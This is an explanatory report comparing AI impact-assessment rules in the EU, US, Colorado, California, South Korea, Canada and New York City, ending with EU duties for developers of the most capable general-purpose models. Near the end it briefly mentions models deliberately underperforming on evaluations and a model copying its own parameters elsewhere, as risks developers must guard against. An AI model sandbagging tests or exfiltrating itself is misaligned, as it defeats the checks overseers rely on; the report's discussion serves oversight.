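The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amendment, which entered into force on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay covers the classification rules, Article 9, the duties of developers and deployers, and Article 27.

The European Parliament and Council give practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would tell developers how to comply were late, as were guidance and many of the national enforcement authorities, and complying without them would have cost much more than expected. This argument is strong for developers, who need to know what "accurate" or "robust" means before they sign a declaration. It is weaker for Article 27, since the bank doesn't need a technical standard to describe whom it refuses.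 Deployers lacked the questionnaire, which the AI Office could have published sooner.

The Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fixed dates let companies plan and stop slow standards bodies from delaying the law indefinitely. But if the standards are late again, the EU will have the same choice in 2027 as it had in 2026.

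The exemption for older systems may matter more than the sixteen months. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the software company lawfully sells the loan model to even one bank in November 2027, it can keep selling that model unchanged, with no new duties. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the banks that use the model would apparently escape Article 27 as well. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Private companies have no such deadline, which gives them a reason to release systems early and then avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make the model fairer.

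### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 law covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and other important services. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, developers had to give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, testing, data and risks. Deployers had to use reasonable care, tell people about the decisions and offer a way to challenge them. They also had to maintain a risk management programme and complete an annual impact assessment covering the system's purpose, its data, the risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it. The state's attorney general could ask to see the assessment, but the public had no right to see it.

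No company ever had to write an impact assessment under Colorado's original law. The legislature postponed the law's start to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB26-189, most of which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the impact assessment, the risk management programme, the duty of care and the duty to report discovered discrimination to the attorney general. Instead, deployers must tell people that they use automated decision-making technology. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must describe the decision and the technology's part in it, and explain how to get more information, correct wrong personal data and ask for human review. Developers must disclose intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and limitations. Developers and deployers must both keep records for at least three years.

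The change followed complaints of overregulation, pressure from the Trump administration against state AI laws, and the recommendations of a bipartisan committee. But in some ways the new law covers more than the old one. The old law exempted many banks and health care organisations, and Goodwin reports that the new one removes or narrows those exemptions. The new law also applies whenever the software's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision, which is probably a lower threshold than the old law's "substantial" factor. The 2024 law might well not have covered the bank, but the bank will now have to write to the people it refuses.

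People who favour replacing annual assessments with notice and correction can point out that a refused applicant would have gained little from an assessment in the bank's files. A notice reaches applicants while they can still do something about the decision. If the bank has confused an applicant with someone of the same name, correction fixes the mistake faster than an annual assessment would.

But refused applicants cannot learn from the notice about the gap between districts that the bank found in its old loan data, because each sees only their own refusal. The postcode on file is accurate, so there is nothing to correct, and a human reviewer who looks at one application at a time may also miss the pattern. Finding it requires comparing the groups, and the 2024 law would have required the deployers it covered to assess the risk of discrimination every year.

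Goodwin expects many companies to keep testing anyway. The new law divides liability for discrimination between developer and deployer by fault and voids contracts that would shift it, so a company defending itself will need evidence that it took care. This is plausible for large firms with good lawyers. But companies also have a reason not to test, since a plaintiff can use a test that finds discrimination as evidence if the company does nothing about it. The law creates no new right for individuals to sue, and the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting. The legislators could have cut most of the annual paperwork and kept a short requirement to compare outcomes between groups, which neither the notices nor the threat of liability reliably replaces.

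### US federal agencies

No comparable US statute covers companies nationwide, but the White House requires assessments from federal agencies. The rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, which Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), signed on 3 April 2025. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and cut bureaucracy, but keeps minimum practices for "high-impact" AI.

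AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on people's access to credit, housing, jobs and government services, and on health, critical infrastructure and sensitive government assets. The memorandum lists fifteen categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, asylum and travel risk assessments, and decisions on federal loans and benefits. An official can decide that a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition, but must record that decision in writing and notify the agency's Chief AI Officer.

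For each high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor the system for harmful effects and changes
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give people who are harmed by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
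- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

The impact assessment required by the American memorandum covers the AI's purpose and expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data and the model, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the effects of not using AI, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must then review the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official must sign for it. The memorandum is stricter on this point than Article 9 of the AI Act, which does not name anyone who must sign for the residual risk, but it also tells agencies to let officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level". In Canada, a system at the highest impact level needs the approval of a committee of ministers.

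The memorandum also requires an agency that rents a model, and cannot inspect the code, model or data, to test it from outside. The agency can query the service and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. This is more useful than Canada's instruction to pick the lowest-scoring answer, though the second method relies on the vendor to report the results honestly.

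Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow the practices, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. One of two exceptions covers pilot projects if they are limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer certifies and tracks them, and people can opt in and out where possible. Agencies must still apply the practices in a pilot where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum length or number of people, so a slow rollout could remain a "pilot" for a long time.

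The Chief AI Officer can also waive any of the practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is broad, and the official who applies it is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. But the officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify the waiver every year. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver with the justification, as far as law and policy allow, though it can keep the impact assessments internal.

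Vought's memorandum excludes national security systems entirely and exempts the intelligence agencies from its rules for high-impact AI. It states that it creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a non-compliant system cannot sue under it. A later director can also rewrite it without Congress, as Vought did with its 2024 predecessor.

### California and South Korea

California requires some AI uses to be assessed under its privacy law. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act took effect on 1 January 2026. They require a business to assess risks before it starts certain kinds of processing, such as selling personal data, handling sensitive data, or using automated technology for significant decisions about credit, housing, education, jobs or health care. Training such technology on personal data can also require an assessment.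 The business has to state its specific purpose, weigh the benefits against the harm to people's privacy, list its safeguards and record who approved the processing. The regulations' stated aim is to restrict or stop processing when the risks outweigh the benefits, which goes further than Article 27 requires.

Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that began before 2026 and continues. They must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. By 1 April 2028, an executive must attest to the agency, under penalty of perjury, that the business did the first assessments. The agency or the attorney general can require a business to submit the full assessments within 30 days. These rules mostly don't apply to the bank, because the Act exempts personal data that a federal financial privacy law already covers. They do apply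 to a retailer that screens job applicants, whereas Article 27 covers the bank and not the retailer.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It defines "high-impact" AI as systems that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed fields, including energy, health care, transport, hiring, loan screening and public services. A company can ask the science ministry to confirm whether its system counts. Under Article 34, companies that offer high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, measures to protect users, human supervision and documentation. Under Article 35, they need only "endeavour" to assess the effect on fundamental rights in advance, though government buyers must give priority to products that have an assessment. A company with no public customers can therefore skip the assessment with little consequence.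 Administrative fines under the Act are capped at 30 million won (roughly 20,000 dollars), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

### How much the software has to matter

These laws also differ on how much the software must influence a decision before they apply. Suppose a loan officer reads every application alongside a model's score and sometimes overrules it. Canada's directive would cover a federal programme that worked like this, because it includes software that only assists an official. Colorado's new law applies if the score is more than a trivial factor. The AI Act applies because the model profiles people. M-25-21 would apply to a federal lender only if the score were a principal basis for the decision, though human involvement does not by itself exempt the use.

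California's test for automated decisions is the narrowest, because it covers only technology that fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. A decision falls outside the test if a human reviewer understands the system's output, considers other information and has the power to change the result. An organisation can therefore avoid an assessment by adding such a reviewer, unless another trigger applies, such as the use of sensitive data. The people affected benefit if the reviewer regularly changes results, but they lose the protection of an assessment for little in return if the reviewer tends to trust the output, as Canadian officials warned that people do.

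| Law or policy | Who assesses | When | Who sees the result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | Organisation responsible for the data processing | Before high-risk processing; in force since 2018 | The organisation; the regulator if the residual risk stays high | The regulator advises and can restrict or ban the processing |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 and conformity assessment | Developer | Before sale and throughout the system's life; from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The regulator on request; a notified body for some biometric systems and products | Declaration, CE mark and, for most Annex III uses, registration |
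| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, providers of public services, and users of credit scoring or life and health insurance AI | Before first use; from 2 December 2027 | The regulator; the public sees a summary from most public authorities | No approval needed; the regulator can investigate |
| Canada's directive | Federal department | Before launch; in force | The public | The score determines the safeguards |
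| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agency | Before deployment; in force | An internal reviewer and the official who accepts the risk; OMB can ask for proof of compliance | The agency must stop non-compliant uses, unless it has a waiver |
| Colorado, SB26-189 | Nobody has to | Notices from 1 January 2027 | People receive notices about the technology and about decisions against them | Explanation, correction and human review |
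| California's privacy regulations | Business | Before new processing; by the end of 2027 for older processing | The privacy agency gets an attestation, and the full text on request | The business should limit or stop processing if the risks outweigh the benefits |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 35 | Company that offers high-impact AI, which only has to "endeavour" to assess | Before offering it; in force since 22 January 2026 | Mainly government buyers | Priority in government purchasing |

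## Do assessments and mitigation plans change what organisations do?

Completing an assessment of a bank's lending model does not in itself change anything for loan applicants. The assessment has worked if it leads the bank to drop or alter the model, if the bank then refuses fewer people who would have repaid, or if a refused applicant can use the document to contest the decision. Researchers and journalists have mostly counted documents because that is easier than measuring these effects. Even when a bank changes its model, it is hard to attribute the change to the assessment. A bank that stops using postcodes as an input, for example, might have done so anyway after a complaint.

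### The April 2026 deadline

US federal agencies offer the most direct test of whether requiring assessments stops projects. M-25-21 gave them until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum safeguards to every high-impact use of AI or end that use. FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied and reported what it learned in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required risk information for 90 high-impact uses in operation, including software that helps staff review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also took four high-impact uses out of operation, by retiring them or moving them back to an earlier stage. The State Department retired a use it had listed as a pilot, although its spokesperson said it had decommissioned none. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short,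 but didn't say how many.

The deadline probably led agencies to stop using a few systems, but it's hard to be sure because agencies also retire software that costs too much or works badly. An agency can also move a tool back to "pre-deployment" and deploy it again later, and it does not have to report on the tool's safeguards in the meantime.

The 90 completed entries also give the public limited information. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets nine risk questions for each deployed high-impact use, seven of them multiple choice. One asks whether the agency has completed an impact assessment, another asks whether anyone has reviewed the use independently, and only one asks the agency to describe the possible impacts in its own words. A patient can learn from the inventory whether an assessment of the colonoscopy software exists, but not whether the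 department changed anything because of it.

Even short inventory answers can show where safeguards are missing. NASA's spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and that nobody had finished an independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements either. Agencies should have stopped any such use that lacked a waiver, but most inventories did not mention waivers.

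Five departments (Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security) neither answered FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory. Homeland Security's safeguards matter more than most because its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs. The department later posted its update, months after the deadline (FedScoop, 2026). The delay was a failure of enforcement. The department had been working through a partial government shutdown, but agencies had known the deadline for a year, and the previous administration had introduced similar practices in March 2024. The assessments may exist even where an inventory is missing, but nobody outside the department can check.

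### Changing the label

The Department of Energy avoided the requirements in another way. It had listed two deployed uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as high-impact: Copilot for Microsoft 365, an AI assistant for office work, and Copilot Studio, which lets customers build their own assistants. In April it relabelled both as not high-impact, so the duties to test, assess and monitor them no longer applied. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system.

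The new labels may well be correct. Using Copilot to draft emails and summarise reports, as laboratory staff might, hardly affects anyone's rights, and OMB lets agencies report such routine uses collectively. But the same staff could ask Copilot to summarise job applications. The label depends on the use the agency describes, and once the agency has described a harmless one, the memorandum no longer requires it to monitor what else people do with the tool. The department did not answer FedScoop's request for comment.

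Labels matter more as agencies use more AI. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), 56 agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses, "and also NASA." FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that Health and Human Services labelled only two of its nearly 450 entries high-impact and had removed that label from several systems.

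Agencies often justify a lower label by pointing out that the software does not make the decision itself. FedScoop reported that Homeland Security decided ELITE, a lead-generating tool from Palantir, was not high-impact because it only produces standardised address data, which is not a "principal basis" for action against anyone. However, that data can still determine which homes officers visit.

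In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, extended this reasoning to hiring. It advised in a memo that AI that evaluates job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data and reasoning before adopting the result. The agency's chief information officer wrote that the memo was for "overly cautious" agencies, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that software can strongly influence an outcome without deciding it.

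Anex-Ries's objection is strongest for the applicants whom the software ranks low. If the software recommends 10 of 500 candidates and an official carefully reads only those 10 files, nobody has reviewed the other 490. The memo's condition arguably fails for those 490, but without an impact assessment or monitoring, the agency may never notice.

An outside reviewer can catch a high-impact use of AI that an agency has failed to identify. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses in April. In September its inspector general found that the inventory omitted a pilot project for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, and judged the project to be high-impact. Managers had disagreed with that classification, even though the model could flag a business's loan as fraudulent. The agency has accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve its process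 for identifying high-impact uses, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports.

Relabelling may also explain why agencies rarely use waivers, since a waiver takes far more paperwork than deciding that a use was never high-impact. No agency disclosed a waiver in the roughly 20 compliance plans covered by FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). By April 2026, the Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver, for a document search tool at Los Alamos that it did not class as high-impact.

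### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. A bias audit is narrower than an impact assessment, because the auditor compares only how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. But the audit is independent and produces public, numerical results, so it is a good test of what disclosure can do.

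The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group the tool selects most often. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum, so it would let an employer publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

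For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so employers of low-paid workers may behave differently.

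The missing audits do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company without an audit is breaking the law or is not covered by it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

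They also surveyed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had kept them out of hiring for New York jobs to comply. The law changed what this company did, by its own account, but applicants may not have benefited. The people who screen them instead could be more or less biased than the software, and no law requires employers to publish how biased those people are.

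The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but selective publication could explain this. In interviews for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A discrimination suit that used a low ratio as evidence could cost an employer far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

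Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 from 31 organisations. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, because each audit reports many ratios and one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%. So some employers publish unfavourable figures, and the law has made public some disparities that applicants could not have known about otherwise.

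### What stricter enforcement could fix

After an audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law firm reports that the responsible department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. This is a serious problem because the system depends on complaints, and applicants often can't tell that software has screened them.

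The department has promised better training and call routing, which would help with these failures. A stricter regulator could also insist on details that the law already requires. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when an employer first used the tool, and only 13 of the 25 audit reports they found for 2023 were followed by one for 2024.

Other problems would remain even if every employer followed the rules. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the law lets auditors exclude those applicants from the calculation if they disclose how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if *s* of a group's *n* known applicants passed, and *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could be as low as *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) or as high as (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

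Suppose a tool passes 45 of 100 women and half of the men, so the ratio of their pass rates is 0.9, and another 30 applicants are of unknown sex. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's pass rate would be 45 ÷ 130, or 35%, and the ratio would fall to 0.69. If it passed them all, the ratio would be 1.15. Across the audits that disclosed the number of unknowns, 70% of ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this case is unlikely, because the unknown applicants will not all belong to one group. If the unknown applicants have the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure is 28%, still far too high for an employer to call its tool free of bias.

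Another problem is that an auditor may pool data from several employers and jobs, so a company can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance because its sample calculation appears to merge all the data into one figure. For example, a tool might pass 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. In each job, the disadvantaged sex passes at 0.67 times the rate of the other, but the pooled ratio is 1 because the tool passes 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women.

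Auditors may also use test data when real data is scarce. At least one audit used randomly generated scores for applicants, so it could not measure how the tool treats real people.

### A classroom experiment

The evidence from agencies and employers gives little indication of whether filling in an assessment changes how people think. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tested this on 38 students in an 80-minute class. In teams of three or four, the students played a machine learning scientist, a product manager and representatives of the users. Each team filled in one of three real templates, from the Canadian government, Microsoft or the US government's council of chief information officers, for an imaginary AI that could hold realistic video conversations. Half the teams assessed it as a general-purpose product and half as a tool for first-round job interviews.

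Afterwards, half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and they assigned machine learning experts slightly more responsibility for dealing with problems. More students also proposed specific safeguards, such as a way to check whether a recording is real.

These are small shifts in a small group, and Johnson and Heidari did not test them for statistical significance. Every team used a template, so the discussion alone might have had the same effect. The students also had no product to sell or manager waiting for approval, whereas a product manager with a launch date might share their concerns and still go ahead.

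The most convincing result is that people apparently look for the harms a form mentions. Microsoft's template specifically asked about stereotyping, and five students who used it listed stereotyping among their top concerns afterwards, while nobody else did. Several who used the American template mentioned children, and only that template asked about them. A template that leaves out a serious harm could therefore make a team less likely to think of it, or at least more confident that its assessment is complete.

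All three templates worked less well for the general-purpose version. Students using the Canadian questionnaire complained most, probably because it asks for the system's end use. One student wrote that it seemed to be for someone who both builds a model and applies it in one field. Others had to pick one answer about the role of humans in the product, though several could apply depending on the customer. Careful teams ran into this too, so it is a problem with the method.

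### Canada's published assessments

By August 2024, more than five years after Canada's duty took effect, federal departments had published 22 assessments, according to Kaye. Nearly half concerned systems at the immigration department.

IT departments often ran the early assessments. Benoit Deshaies of the Treasury Board Secretariat told Kaye that technical staff without a background in law or human rights may be poorly equipped for the task. Deshaies and a colleague, Dawn Hall, said the assessments had improved as departments brought in lawyers and specialists in the relevant field, particularly at the immigration department. Both officials help run the scheme, so their judgement is not independent, but it is plausible because the students in the classroom study also struggled with legal questions. Departments do not have to consult the Secretariat's team.

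Outsiders can use published assessments to learn how a government tool works. Canada's immigration department published an assessment of a tool that sorts applications for a youth work permit programme, and attached an analysis of how the tool affects people by gender and age. British Columbia immigration lawyer William Tao and other lawyers had requested such analyses before, mostly without success. From this one they learned that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants.

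A lawyer who knows this can explain a client's unusual travel history in the application or, after a refusal, ask how the tool treated it. Kaye does not describe Tao overturning a decision this way, or the department changing a tool in response. The most useful facts were in the attachment, which the department rarely released, so the standard questionnaire alone would have helped less. Still, this is the best evidence that a published assessment can help someone outside the organisation.

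American inventories give outsiders less information. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* notes that agencies usually describe a system in one sentence and in practice generally don't consult the public. An applicant's lawyer could learn from such an entry that a tool exists, but probably not which facts about a client it uses.

### Whether fewer people come to harm

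None of these studies measured whether assessments or mitigation plans reduce harm, or compared organisations that had to write them with similar ones that did not. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot know whether the New York law is reducing or increasing discrimination in hiring, because too much about the tools remains hidden.

In principle, researchers could use Canada's scoring system to make such a comparison. Systems just above and just below the cutoff between Levels II and III are similar in risk but have different safeguards, so researchers could count the wrongful refusals in each group. But there are only 22 assessments, spread over four levels, which is far too few for this comparison. In the United States, agencies can keep their assessments internal, so researchers can't check whether an agency followed an assessment's recommendations.

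Researchers could still answer this question in New York. A good study would compare selection rates for the same tool before and after July 2023, for jobs both in the city and elsewhere. Employers and software companies may hold that data, but the law requires employers to publish only a summary of their most recent audit. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that some new audits overwrote the old ones at the same web address.

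## What must developers of the most capable general-purpose models do?

Most of the laws covered so far require someone to assess a particular use of AI, such as scoring loan applications or deciding benefit claims. That leaves out uses that the developer never intended and the user won't assess, such as a criminal using a chatbot to break into a hospital's network. The EU's AI Act therefore places a second set of duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, however their customers use the models. California and New York have followed with narrower laws.

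The Act calls the dangers it targets systemic risks. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread through products that other companies build on a model. One bank's unfair refusals would not normally qualify, so they remain a matter for the bank and the rules on high-risk uses.

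It makes practical sense to regulate the model as well as its uses, because usually only the developer can retrain a model, test it without its safeguards or withdraw it from every customer at once. If a model can write working attack code, having thousands of honest customers each assess that danger might not make anyone safer.

### Articles 51 to 55

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has such capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

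The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. That can happen while the model is still in training. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this. If the Commission has designated a model as having systemic risk, the developer can ask for a reassessment only after six months and only with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

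The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out duties for all developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

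The duty to inform other companies partly addresses the problem Edwards described, in which the organisation responsible for a use knows the least about the model. A software company that builds a loan assistant on a general-purpose model can ask for the model's documentation. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice should normally supply it within 14 days, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI.

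The developers of models with systemic risk have four more duties under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the Act's text:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion

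These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses but not these duties.

### The Code of Practice and the safety framework

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk is acceptable. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a voluntary code that adds detail, and published the code on 10 July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains ten commitments and is far more specific about process than Article 9 is for high-risk systems.

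A developer that signs must first write a safety framework, which sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. In it, the developer defines risk tiers, describes the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimates when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before it releases a model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. At least once a year, it must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it.

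The framework also has to specify who is responsible. A board committee or similar independent body should oversee the process. The executives who run research or products should own the risks their work creates, and another executive who runs neither should monitor them. Someone else has to assure the board that the arrangement works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist for this part of the Code, which it finds most in need of clarification.

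### Following one risk through the Code

The Code requires every signatory to include four risks in its assessment: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "cyber offence", meaning help with large and sophisticated cyberattacks. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

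For each risk, the developer writes scenarios. In one, a gang with little technical skill uses the model to find flaws in hospital software and demands a ransom from dozens of hospitals. In another, a skilled team uses many copies of the model to attack a power company. The developer uses the scenarios to decide whose abilities to imitate in its tests. It would learn little about the second scenario by having an employee type a few questions into the chatbot.

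The developer then analyses the risk. It evaluates the model and gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past attacks and interviews with security experts. Its testers must be as skilled as the attackers in the scenarios and give the model the tools it is likely to have when people use it. They must also guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must test the model too, unless the developer searches early and cannot find any, or the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

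The result is an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability and a sum of money, but the Code also accepts a label such as "moderate". Accepting labels is understandable, since nobody has good data on how often a future model will help someone attack a hospital. But two developers could then get similar test results from similar models and describe the risk in ways that the AI Office cannot easily compare.

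Next, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. For cyber offence, the risk tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. Suppose the developer tests the model on 40 simulated company networks, and its top tier starts when a model can take over 10 of them without human help. Because tests can miss abilities and models often improve after release, the developer leaves a safety margin by treating a result of 7 or more as reaching that tier. The new model takes over 8, so the developer needs the safeguards it listed for the top tier before releasing it.

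These safeguards could include training the model to refuse requests for attack code, filtering what users type and what the model answers, and giving only vetted security professionals access to its full abilities. The Code requires the safeguards to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. The developer therefore tests the model again with the safeguards in place, and if the risk is still unacceptable, it must not release the model until it has reduced the risk further. If the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, users can remove the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing, so the developer cannot rely on either safeguard.

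A thief who copies a model's parameters can use it free of the developer's control, so the Code treats security as a separate commitment. At a minimum, the developer must protect the model against insiders and against outside criminals comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The insiders include the model itself, which might copy its own parameters elsewhere. The Code does not name foreign intelligence services, which have far more money and time, so a developer has to plan for them only if it counts them among the attackers it expects. A developer is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable model, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

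### The model report

The developer records all of this in a model report for the AI Office. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. For the programming model, it would include the result of 8 out of 40, how the testers got it, how the safeguards changed it, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also include any available reports from the outside evaluators and the developer's plans for changing the model over the next six months.

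The random samples help readers catch misleading test scores. If a test crashed halfway through or the model refused to attempt it, the score would make the model look harmless, and a reader could discover the mistake only by reading the model's output. The AI Office can ask for more samples if five are not enough.

The developer has to submit the report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model, but doesn't need the Office's approval. It can take up to 15 more business days if it provides the main justification without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. By the time an official spots a flaw, millions of people may already be using the model. The Act's enforcement therefore depends on what the Commission can do after release.

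The developer must update the report if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. If it plans to give the programming model new tools that would undermine those reasons, it must redo the assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny of developers' work. Outsiders could judge whether 10 networks out of 40 is a sensible threshold without seeing the attack code, though some secrecy is reasonable because a full account of the cyber tests could help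 attackers.

### Monitoring and incidents

After release, the developer has to keep looking for signs that it misjudged the risk. It can analyse how people use the model, collect reports from users, and search public forums and known malware for signs of the model's use. It must also give outside researchers free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer cannot normally delay their publications for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, or retaliate against researchers who follow its rules.

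If the ransomware gang succeeds, the developer has five days to send the AI Office an initial report. Other incidents have different deadlines:

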